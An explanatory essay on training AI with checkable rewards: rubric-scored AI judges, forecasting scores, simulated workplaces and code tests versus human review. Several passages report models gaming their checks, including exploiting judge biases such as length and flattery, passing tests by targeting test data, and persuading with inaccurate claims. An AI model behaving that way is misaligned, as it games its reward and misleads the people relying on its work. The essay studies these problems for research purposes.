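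The results of a price change are noisy, but a large online shop can measure them by showing different prices to randomly chosen visitors. Suppose a lower price raises the share who buy from 2% to 2.2%. Detecting this with the same error rates as in the law firm example takes about 81,000 visitors per group, which a site with a million visitors a day gets in about four hours. The shop needs far more observations than the law firm but gets them much sooner. The experiment wouldn't show whether customers later felt cheated and left, or whether a competitor would cut its own prices in response.

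Randomization can also fill gaps in hiring records. In the field experiment in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, a large company trained an algorithm to predict which software engineers would pass its interviews. The algorithm then randomly overrode the choices of experienced human screeners. This can give interviews to candidates the screeners would have rejected, revealing how they perform. An earlier version of the other hiring study, *Hiring as Exploration* (2024), describes randomizing the screening method as the ideal comparison, but its data came from company archives.

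Such experiments estimate the average effect of a policy on a group, but they can't show how a particular person would have done if the company had treated them differently. They also have to run long enough to measure performance on the job, which an experiment that ends with the interview doesn't do.

Reorganizations are harder to test because a company has fewer units to compare. A chain with 50 branches could reorganize 25 at random and leave the rest alone. With 80% power at the 5% significance level, the smallest effect it could detect would be about 0.8 standard deviations. If the standard deviation of annual sales growth across branches is 10 percentage points, the reorganization would have to change growth by about 8 points. Smaller effects could easily be valuable but would probably go undetected.

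Strategic decisions often affect the whole company, which leaves no control group. Researchers can compare companies that merged with companies that didn't, but boards choose mergers for reasons that also affect later profits. This difficulty helps explain why executives have the lowest score of any seniority level on the RL Feasibility Index. Some of their work can still be checked, such as forecasts of next quarter's sales, but an accurate forecast doesn't show that the company is in the right business.

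### Persuasion

If checkability matters more than whether a task is social, AI should do well at social tasks with immediate, measurable results. Persuasion is a useful test. The UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford compared AI with human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in June. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again.

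AI shifted opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters, who included four world champions, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

These results fit the sorting, but they don't show that training on persuasion outcomes produced the skill. The researchers instructed existing models to use particular strategies and didn't describe how developers had trained those models. Much of the advantage seems to have come from how quickly AI can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching.

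The immediate rating is also a poor proxy for lasting persuasion. In September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. Neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the charity experiment. A model trained on immediate ratings would get most of its reward for effects that fade.

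Such a reward might also do little to encourage honesty. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false. Hackenburg and colleagues are withholding most of the transcripts, partly because they could be used with the persuasion results to train persuasive models.

### People also learn from poor feedback

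Lawyers and managers become competent without seeing thousands of comparable outcomes, so AI systems may be able to do the same. A new lawyer reads old judgments, copies experienced colleagues and gets corrections on drafts before a court sees them. Language models can also learn from legal texts and expert corrections. The lack of an outcome check is a bigger obstacle to improving on what experts already do, because an unusual strategy may look like a mistake to them even if it would win more cases.

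This reply also assumes that professionals learn a great deal from experience, which isn't always true. The canvassers in the persuasion study had held a median of about 10,000 conversations. They shifted opinions by 6.9 points, compared with 7.2 for amateurs selected through a tournament, although canvassing experience may not carry over well to text chats. After coaching in which they saw how much each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's mind and what AI would have written instead, the debaters improved by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance.

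Li and colleagues found almost no relationship between how likely recruiters were to select an applicant and whether the company eventually hired that person. Kleinberg and colleagues, who studied bail decisions, concluded that judges treat noise as useful information. If poor feedback has limited human experts this much, AI may not need very good feedback to match them. The conventional hiring model was a fairly simple statistical program trained on the company's own incomplete records, yet the applicants it chose had an estimated hiring rate about three times that of the recruiters' choices. But neither the model nor the recruiters could learn how well the rejected applicants would have done the job.

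## Rubrics and AI judges for work without a correct answer

A rubric lets a developer automate the kind of correction that new lawyers get on their drafts. An expert or a language model writes the criteria and their weights. An AI judge marks each criterion as met or not, and a program works out the reward:

reward = weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight.

### Scoring a legal memo

Suppose a bakery bought a faulty oven and asks whether it can sue the manufacturer for lost profits. The rubric for the lawyer's memo has five criteria:

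| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Explains how the oven breaches the contract | 5 |
| Explains the clause that caps damages | 5 |
| Estimates the lost profits from sales records | 4 |
| Cites relevant cases on lost profits | 4 |
| Recommends what the bakery should do | 2 |

A memo that omits only the recommendation scores 18/20 = 0.90, and one that overlooks only the cap scores 0.75.

Suppose the contract also requires any lawsuit to begin within a year of delivery, and the oven arrived 14 months ago. A memo that meets all five criteria and advises the bakery to sue scores 1.0, even though the claim is probably too late. A short memo that explains the breach, points out the deadline and advises against suing meets only the first and last criteria, so it scores 7/20 = 0.35. If these are the only two attempts, the first gets a training weight of +0.325 and the second −0.325, so training makes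 the bad advice more likely.

A sixth criterion about the deadline would reverse the ranking if its weight were more than 13, though whoever writes the rubric would have to know that the deadline matters. A developer can add criteria for common traps to every legal rubric, but clients often pay lawyers to find a problem nobody had thought of.

### Evidence that rubric rewards work

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained 7-billion-parameter models on about 20,000 medical questions and a similar number of science questions. They used a stronger language model to write 7 to 20 criteria for each question, based on a reference answer. GPT-4o-mini then judged 16 attempts per question. The most successful version gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for a single score from 1 to 10, instead of adding up separate marks. The baseline used the same judge and scale without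 a rubric.

The rubric-trained models beat this baseline by up to 31% (relative) on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and 7% (relative) on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The HealthBench result is weak evidence by itself, because GPT-4o-mini also graded the test, and the models may just have learned to write answers that it scores highly. GPQA-Diamond is multiple choice, so its gain is more trustworthy, but it doesn't measure the quality of open-ended answers.

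Part of the benefit came from the reference answers. On 1,000 HealthBench conversations kept out of training, the baseline scored 23.9%. Giving the judge a reference answer raised the score to 31.7%, and rubrics written without reference answers raised it to 32.0%. Rubrics based on reference answers raised it to 35.9%, slightly more than the 34.8% from rubrics written by people.

A model that writes rubrics can also copy mistakes from the question. One published science question asks about "immulcifiers", apparently a garbled form of "emulsifiers", and its rubric lists explaining "immulcifiers" as an important criterion.

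The best evidence from 2026 comes from *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), which mainly trained models to write short fiction. When a model was trained on a single criterion, such as plot coherence, its stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then fell. The method therefore adds a criterion every 100 steps and gives the newest criterion half of the total weight. A frozen copy of the original model compares the stories in pairs, and the reward on each criterion is the share of comparisons a story wins, so a story that beats five of seven others gets 5/7.

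Three professional annotators each made 500 comparisons and preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. The annotators had no part in the training reward, so this is much better evidence of real improvement. They didn't compare the new method with training on a fixed rubric, but GPT-5.2, which wasn't the training judge either, preferred the new method's stories to the fixed-rubric ones 71.4% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's in 59.2% of comparisons but gave them a slightly lower average rubric score.

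Motwani and colleagues also report a 14.6% improvement on HealthBench, compared with 8.3% for a fixed rubric. They built their 13 training criteria from HealthBench's rubrics, so the test overlaps with the training.

### Rewarding a reference answer without a judge

A developer with a reference answer doesn't need a judge. The model writes out its reasoning, and a program calculates the probability that the model will then produce the reference answer. The program can use this probability as the reward. If the probability is 10% after one piece of reasoning and 2% after another, about 10% and 2% of sampled answers would match the reference, so the program doesn't need to sample answers and compare them.

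Zhou, Liu and colleagues call this method VeriFree (*Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers*, 2026). It matched or beat training with a model-based verifier on general-knowledge, science and mathematics benchmarks while using less compute.

These benchmarks mostly have short answers. If a reference answer is 500 tokens long and the model gives each token an 80% chance, the probability of the whole answer is 0.8⁵⁰⁰, or less than 10⁻⁴⁸. JEPO, the method in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), uses the logarithm of the probability, which is a manageable −112 in this example. It was as effective as verifiable rewards on mathematics problems with short answers, and did better on data that included long proofs, where answer matching could use only some of the examples. But the tests measured loose matches with reference answers and the probability of reference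 texts, and neither shows that a new proof is valid.

Both methods favour answers worded like the reference. If the reference says the bakery's claim "is time-barred", a model that reasons well but writes that the bakery "has waited too long" would get a lower reward. If the reference memo overlooked the deadline, training would teach the model to overlook it too. Where several strategies are reasonable, comparing answers with a single reference rewards only one of them.

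### How benchmarks measure professional work

*GDPval*, OpenAI's blind comparison of work by professionals and models, has 1,320 tasks, 220 of them public. In 2025, graders rated the best model's work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons, and the best model in later results reached roughly 74%. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that graders may sometimes have guessed the source, partly because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The tasks include all the necessary context, which people at work often have to find for themselves.

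Artificial Analysis runs the 220 public tasks and uses a panel of AI judges instead of experts to grade the work. Its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* reports Elo ratings, in which a larger lead means a higher chance of winning a comparison. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had 1,866 points, Meta's Muse Wonder Full 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 1,856, differences well within the margin of error. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is fixed at 1,600, and on the usual Elo scale Claude Opus 5.5 would win about 82% of comparisons with it. The ratings compare models only with each other, so they don't show how often a model matches a professional.

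Other benchmarks score each piece of work against a rubric. HealthBench has 5,000 conversations with criteria written by physicians. In September 2026, OpenAI reported length-adjusted scores on a newer version for professional use of 63.4% for GPT-6 Astra, 60.9% for Claude Fable 5 and 60.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also created HealthBench, so it has an interest in the result. APEX-Agents tests agents on long professional-services tasks that involve several applications. PRBench and ProfBench cover fields such as law, finance and consulting.

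AI judges vary widely in how well they agree with experts. On *GDPval*, OpenAI's automated grader came within five percentage points of the agreement between two experts. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared three leading models with human graders in medicine and science. The models scored 79.4 to 81.3 out of 100 on a measure that weights "met" and "not met" verdicts equally, about as well as human graders agree with each other. But in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge tuned to 80% agreement with people on 15 software projects reached only 51.9% on the full set of 54. Developers therefore can't assume that a judge will be as accurate on new work as on the work used to tune it.

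### What happens when a model trains against a judge

Agreement measured before training can also fall during training. Mahmoud and colleagues trained models with either GPT-4o-mini, the judge Gunjal and colleagues had used, or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and counted how often a panel of three stronger models unanimously disagreed.

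With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of rejected verdicts rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. The model was increasingly producing answers that the judge, which hadn't changed, got wrong. The medical model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share of rejected verdicts stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't trend upwards.

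In about a third of the errors, the judge passed an answer that met only one part of a criterion with several parts. In another fifth, it passed an answer that was merely on the right topic. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the types of error occurred in almost the same proportions. A second AI judge may therefore miss many of the same faults as the first, and the panel may miss some of them too.

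A better judge also can't fix a rubric that leaves things out. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, panel members preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

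The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. It's easy to list what an answer should include, but hard to list every way it could be wrong or misleading. As training went on, the answers became longer and contained more claims, including more incorrect ones. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that this correlation doesn't prove the rubrics caused the decline.

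Judges also have biases. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus random noise. Training exploits the bias, and the paper's examples include favouring long answers, flattery and answers that claim to be correct.

Higher rubric scores don't always come with longer answers, though. In a small experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 while answers became 33% shorter. The task was to follow precise instructions, where adding material probably helps less.

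### Attempts to fix the problem

A stronger judge clearly helps but costs more per verdict. Another approach is to give the judge more information to check the work against. On the legal benchmark Harvey LAB-AA, three AI judges grade each criterion, and a further check compares the work with its source documents. According to Artificial Analysis, work that contains a material fabrication gets no credit, even if it passes every criterion. This addresses false statements, but not necessarily omissions, such as leaving out the bakery's deadline.

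Brown (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards*, recommends having judges examine finished attempts and turning what they find into new criteria, because mistakes are easier to recognize in hindsight. Brown works for Prime Intellect, which sells tools for this kind of training.

Other researchers change the rubric during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step. When Motwani and colleagues tried a similar method on fiction, it did better than a fixed rubric on one benchmark (a 65.7% win rate against the original model, compared with 57.5%) but worse on another (55.4% compared with 61.1%). Adding criteria gradually and comparing stories in pairs did better on both. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) trains the rubric writer alongside the model. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair a rubric's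 defects before training starts.

A developer can also stop training before the model's answers get worse. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric visible, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without it. This likelihood stopped rising at about the time the panel's scores peaked, while the training judge's score kept increasing. The test needs no outside judge, but it can't detect an incomplete rubric.

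### Whether a rubric makes work verifiable

An AI judge with a rubric can grade work cheaply, so it can meet Wei's conditions of speed, scalability and continuous reward. It doesn't create an objective truth where experts disagree. How closely its verdicts match real quality has to be measured, and the match may differ for each task, judge and model and can change within a single training run. Such work is therefore verifiable only to the extent that someone has compared the verdicts with better evidence of quality.

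Expert grading is affordable for this purpose. At an hour each, 200 blind comparisons would take one expert five weeks. If the expert preferred the trained model's work 60% of the time, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points, enough to be fairly confident of an improvement. Repeating the test during training would show whether the judge's scores kept rising after the expert's ratings had stopped improving. For short fiction, readers' preferences may be the best ground truth. For the bakery's memo, the expert would also need to read the contract, since nothing in the memo indicates the deadline.

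## Forecasting, simulation and synthetic workplaces as sources of checks

The bakery could also ask its lawyer for a forecast, such as the probability that a court would dismiss the claim as too late. If the bakery then sues, the forecast can be checked against the court's decision without a rubric. Developers can do the same with other open-ended work by turning judgements into forecasts that can be checked against later events. They can also simulate a customer, business or office, where they control the outcome and don't have to wait for it.

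### The Brier score

The usual score for a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't.

A forecaster who believes the chance is 70%, and says so, expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Saying 90% to sound more decisive gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, no better than saying 50%. In general, someone who believes q and says p expects

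q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first part depends only on how uncertain the event is. The second is zero only if p equals q, so honesty gives the best expected score. Scores with this property are called strictly proper. Other reasonable-looking scores lack it. If the score used the plain difference instead of its square, the same forecaster would expect a score of 0.42 by saying 70% and 0.30 by saying 100%. Lower scores are better, so the forecaster would do best to exaggerate.

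Honest forecasts score better only on average, though. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 90% has a 70% chance of scoring better on that question than one who says 70%. With the same error rates as in the law firm example, detecting the exaggeration would take about 165 independent questions.

In training, the reward is the negative Brier score. The standard version of GRPO distorts this incentive by dividing each attempt's weight by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and half of a model's attempts forecast 85% and half forecast 95%. The 95% forecast scores 0.02 better if the event happens and 0.18 worse if it doesn't, so the two forecasts score equally well on average. After the division, every weight is +1 or −1. The 95% forecast gets +1 whenever the event happens, which is nine times in ten, so training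 makes the model overconfident.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. With the division, 39.3% of their model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without it, the share was 7.9%, but the model sometimes produced gibberish or switched to Chinese, so they added penalties for that.

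### Training on questions that have already resolved

Many forecasting questions take weeks or months to resolve, and waiting for the answers would make training as slow as laboratory science. Developers avoid the wait by using questions that have already resolved, but after the cutoff date of the model's training data. They can then score a forecast at once, even though the model was not trained on the answer.

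Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, where people bet on events, and 100,000 more generated by a language model. The model saw each question only once, in date order, because repeated passes taught it the outcomes. On 1,265 later questions, the untrained model had an average Brier score of 0.215, where lower is better. The trained model scored 0.190 when the researchers combined seven of its forecasts per question. OpenAI's o1 scored 0.202, and the market's prices scored 0.151. The trained system therefore closed about two-fifths of the gap between the untrained model and the market.

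Prediction markets have a limited supply of questions, so for *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) generated their own from about 248,000 news articles. One language model drafted up to three questions per article, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date. Another discarded unclear questions and rewrote those that gave away the answer. They kept 52,183 of about 745,000 drafts. The model they trained, OpenForecaster, has to give an answer and its confidence in that answer.

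One version of the Brier score gives 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer with confidence q and −q² for a wrong one, so higher is better. It rewards a model for stating its true confidence but gives it little reason to attempt hard questions. A guess with a 5% chance of being right, stated with 5% confidence, scores 0.0025 on average, compared with zero for giving up. A model trained on this score alone answered "Unknown", with almost no confidence, about 40% of the time. Adding a full point for a right answer raises the average score for the same guess to 0.0525, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. The extra point doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so the model still scores best by stating its true confidence.

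OpenForecaster, which has only 8 billion parameters, scored better than GPT-OSS-120B on 302 questions from May to August 2025. Xu et al. (*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, 2026) note that nobody has tested whether OpenForecaster's skill carries over to betting real money or to tournaments against experts.

Studies from 2026 report gains with larger models. *Future-as-Label* (2026) reports a 27% improvement in a 32-billion-parameter model's Brier score. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, the British start-up Mantic describes training gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions. The model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. This was slightly higher than the score of Gemini 3 Pro, the best general model in the comparison. Without Mantic's research summaries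 and forecasting tools, training added three points instead of seven.

Forecasters also have to find evidence, so in *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to search as well as to state probabilities. It forecast each of 1,028 events on several dates, reading news from before each date, so one outcome provided several rewards. On 230 later events, its Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626. These scores look worse than Turtel and colleagues' because this version of the Brier score adds up the errors for every possible outcome. Giving all outcomes equal probability would score 0.771.

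### How answers leak

Training forecasting models on resolved questions works only if the models can't recall the answers or look them up. Otherwise, training rewards them for doing that instead of forecasting.

Search engines are one source of leaks. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched Google for 393 resolved questions, limiting results to pages from before each question opened. For 41% of the questions, at least one page revealed the answer. For example, a 2016 article had a box of related stories that mentioned a North Korean missile launch in December 2023. On 93 questions chosen because each had a page revealing the answer, a model scored 0.24 with clean pages and 0.11 with pages that revealed or strongly suggested the answer (lower is better). The average effect over all questions would be smaller.

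Including a question in a test can also reveal its answer. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so if a 2025 test includes the question as resolved, the answer must be no. They also warn that the dates developers give for the end of a model's training data are approximate, so the data may include some of the outcomes.

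To detect leakage, researchers often compare a model's scores on events from before and after its training data ended. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this comparison is uninformative. Four of five leading models did better on older questions even though every question had resolved after their training data ended, because the information in that data becomes more outdated over time.

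Even a vague memory of the outcome can make a forecaster look much more skilled. If the forecast without that memory is 40% and the event happens, the Brier score, which measures squared error, is 0.36. A memory that moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, cuts the score by three-quarters, to 0.09.

Chandak and colleagues searched a frozen news archive instead of the live web, and used only articles published at least a month before the question resolved. When they trained on questions that still leaked the answer, the model got worse at forecasting. *FutureWorld* (2026) avoids leaks by asking about events whose outcomes are still unknown and rewarding the model once they resolve. It reports improvement over eight days of training, but having to wait for outcomes limits the method to questions that resolve quickly.

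### AI and human forecasters

In February 2026, Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting tournaments, said its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. AI seems to have caught up sooner. An analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute in July suggested that AI had matched superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

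*Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, explains that parity here means the two groups' results are statistically indistinguishable, and compares the tournament results to exhibition matches. Luck also matters more for winning a tournament than for having a good average score. Paleka and colleagues point out that if many questions depend on one election, a forecaster who bets everything on one candidate has a good chance of coming first.

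These results are weak evidence that forecasting works as a training reward, because Mantic beat most of the professionals in the autumn 2025 Cup using models it hadn't trained to forecast. The Hindustan Times article attributes much of the recent progress to the general growth of language models, while the best systems also add specialized data or have several models debate the answer.

### What good forecasts leave out

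Somebody still has to choose the questions. A model could accurately forecast a company's sales and staff turnover but miss the invention that will make the company's product obsolete, because nobody asked about it. Mantic's co-founder Toby Shevlane says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that the most advanced systems can now write their own questions. The Brier score can't train them to choose good ones, because the easiest way to get a perfect score is to ask questions with obvious answers, such as whether the sun will rise.

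Decisions also require forecasts of what would follow from each option. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on such conditional questions about a year earlier, it did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts there thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters.

Conditional questions are also harder to use for training. If a shop asks for forecasts of next year's sales with and without a price cut, only one can be scored, because the other situation won't happen. Even a correct forecast can mislead, because shops often cut prices when demand is weak. A model could correctly predict low sales after a price cut, and the manager might wrongly conclude that the cut would cause them.

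### Simulated customers, markets and businesses

In a simulation, the developer can go back and try the other price, but only on simulated customers.

The benchmark tau-bench, from the company Sierra, simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. One language model plays the customer, with hidden instructions about what to ask for. The model being tested has a written policy to follow and tools for looking up and changing orders. At the end, a program checks whether the database is in the state that correct handling of the request would produce. Brown counts this kind of check among the easy cases, because it gives a definite result however the conversation went. But it can't detect whether a real customer would have hung up halfway through.

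Vending-Bench, from the company Andon Labs, gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine. The model orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee, and a formula determines how much customers buy. The score is what the business is worth at the end, including cash and unsold stock.

A model trained this way would learn whatever the formula assumes. Suppose a machine sells 100 cans a day at $2 each, and each can costs $1, for a daily profit of $100. If the formula predicts that raising the price to $2.20 would reduce sales to 85 cans, the predicted profit rises to $102 and the model learns to charge more. If real customers would buy only 75 cans at that price, the actual profit would fall to $90.

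Anthropic and Andon Labs came closest to a direct comparison in 2025, when they had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. The shop lost money, although the stronger models usually made a profit in Vending-Bench. Customers talked Claude into discounts, and Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost. Vending-Bench's simulated customers responded to prices but couldn't haggle. This was only one shop, with customers who enjoyed testing Claude, and a later phase with newer models and better tools went better.

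Turtel and colleagues simulated a market by replaying recorded prices. One-share bets on every test question would have earned their model $52 and o1 $39, after costs of one cent per bet. The replay can't show how large bets would have moved prices. Real bets are a better test. The Hindustan Times article reports that the forecasting company FutureSearch had gained 6% since June on an initial $100,000, though a few months is a short record.

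Brown recommends improving simulators by repeatedly comparing them with records from the real system. This should work well for simulating software, which usually responds to the same command in the same way. Customers are harder to simulate this way because no record shows how they would respond to an offer nobody has made.

### Building a synthetic workplace

A synthetic workplace copies the software of an office. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink describe start-ups that build virtual machines with an email inbox, a Slack account, coding tools and a web browser, so that an AI system can learn a whole white-collar job. A developer who wanted to train a model to catch duplicate invoices might proceed as follows:

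1. Build copies of an email program and an accounting program, and fill them with the records of an invented company, including 400 invoices.
2. Plant the answer by having a supplier send one of the invoices again. Brown recommends working backwards in this way because the developer then knows that the task has a solution.
3. Write a program that confirms that the model has blocked the duplicate and left the other 400 invoices alone. Without the second condition, a model could pass by blocking everything.
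4. Save the starting state, so that each attempt can begin from it.
5. Have models attempt the task, to make sure that it is neither too easy nor too hard, and have others look for ways to cheat. Brown also suggests short training runs, since some faults appear only once training starts.

If the model also has to write to the supplier, an AI judge can score the email against a rubric.

### Who builds them and what they cost

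Mechanize, a start-up founded in 2025 to eventually automate all work, sells environments to AI developers. Other suppliers include Surge AI and Mercor, which also sell training data. AI companies can also collect training data in their own offices. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink mention that Meta has begun recording its employees' mouse movements, keystrokes and screens to train agents.

Most information about spending is second-hand. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, but this doesn't mean the company spent it. People in the industry have told Epoch AI that a task typically costs about $200 to $2,000. At $1,000 each, $1 billion would buy a million tasks. The software tasks built automatically from old bug fixes cost less than five cents each.

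Most of the cost comes before the first attempt, so the approach favours work that many people do. Suppose it costs $5 million to build the environments for an occupation that pays $50,000 a year, and the trained model saves 1% of wages. That is $500 per worker a year, so an occupation with 10,000 workers would recover the cost in a year. One with a million workers would recover it 100 times over in that time, while in one with 1,000 workers the model would have to save 10% of wages to break even.

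These figures are hypothetical, and they overstate the developer's return from automating the large occupation. A million bookkeepers don't all use the same software or follow the same rules, so the developer might need many environments. The developer also gets only part of the savings. The RL Feasibility Index leaves out this calculation, as Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink acknowledge, so two occupations with the same score can differ greatly in how much anyone would pay to automate them.

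### Whether this makes most office work trainable

There is a good case that simulated workplaces can provide checks for many office occupations. Office workers spend much of their time reading and changing records, and a developer can copy those records, reset them and inspect the result. One copy of an email program can serve hundreds of occupations. AI agents can also help build and refine these simulations, which should lower the fixed cost and make them worthwhile for smaller occupations. According to Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, OpenAI reportedly expects the whole economy to become a "Reinforcement Learning Machine", with AI systems training on recordings of professionals at work.

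The main objection is that, like a test suite or a rubric, the check covers only what its designers thought of. If they plant exact copies of invoices, a model can pass by comparing invoice numbers, but a real supplier might send the same bill under a new number or with a small correction. An experienced clerk might also notice that a supplier's bank details have changed, a possible sign of fraud, but a model gets no reward for noticing this unless somebody has built a task around it.

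Designers can add such cases once they know about them. This should work well for payroll and order processing, where people tend to notice errors because they get the wrong pay or goods. Payroll clerks and order clerks also have some of the highest scores on the RL Feasibility Index, at about 75 and 74. Adding cases would work less well for an executive's job. A developer could copy an executive's inbox and reset it repeatedly, but would still have to decide which replies were good for the company.

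## Passing a check and doing valuable work

Suppose an accountant asks for a program that sends reminders to customers who haven't paid, and a model writes one that passes every test. The tests may not check for something the accountant wanted, such as code that another programmer can follow. The model may have exploited the tests, for example by finding the list of test customers and emailing only them. Or the program may work well and still bring in little money, because the customers are disputing their bills.

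These problems need different fixes. Adding criteria to a check can fix an omission but may not stop a model from cheating. A program that nobody needs isn't useful even if its check is complete and hard to cheat.

### Code that passes its tests

METR's *Research Update* (2025), an early comparison of tests with human review, evaluated Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' developers had taken 1.3 hours per task on average. The model's code passed the developers' tests in 38% of attempts. Staff at METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed 15 attempts, each at a different task, and found none ready to add to the project's main code.

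Four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one didn't correctly do what the task required. METR roughly estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to fix an attempt that had passed, about a third of the time the average task had originally taken. So the model's code could still have saved a developer time, depending on how long it took to find the problems.

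METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is better evidence because the reviewers were maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches (proposed code changes) for 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified, along with 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers didn't know who or what had written each patch, and they accepted only 68% of the human ones. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% rate got an adjusted score of 50%.

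Even after this adjustment, acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below test pass rates. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

They gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't fix the issue, had bugs, or broke other code. These are ordinary false passes that a better test suite might have caught. Other patches worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests didn't check. Claude Opus 4's patches were accepted barely more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of its failures were only about code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models.

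Each model had a single attempt, which put it at a disadvantage to human developers, who usually get comments and revise. METR made acceptance easier by asking the maintainers to ignore missing tests. It doesn't claim that the models were incapable of satisfying maintainers, and it expects better prompting to fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later ones may do better. Test scores seemed to rise about 10 points a year faster than acceptance rates, but the difference was no longer significant when METR included only models that had been the best at their release.

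### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, covers a wider range of work, including architecture, product design, video and audio. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers on Upwork had already completed for pay. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the projects took a median of 11.5 hours and an average of 28.9. Three trained evaluators compare the AI's files with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good. This standard leaves out much less than a test suite does, because an evaluator can object to anything a client would notice.

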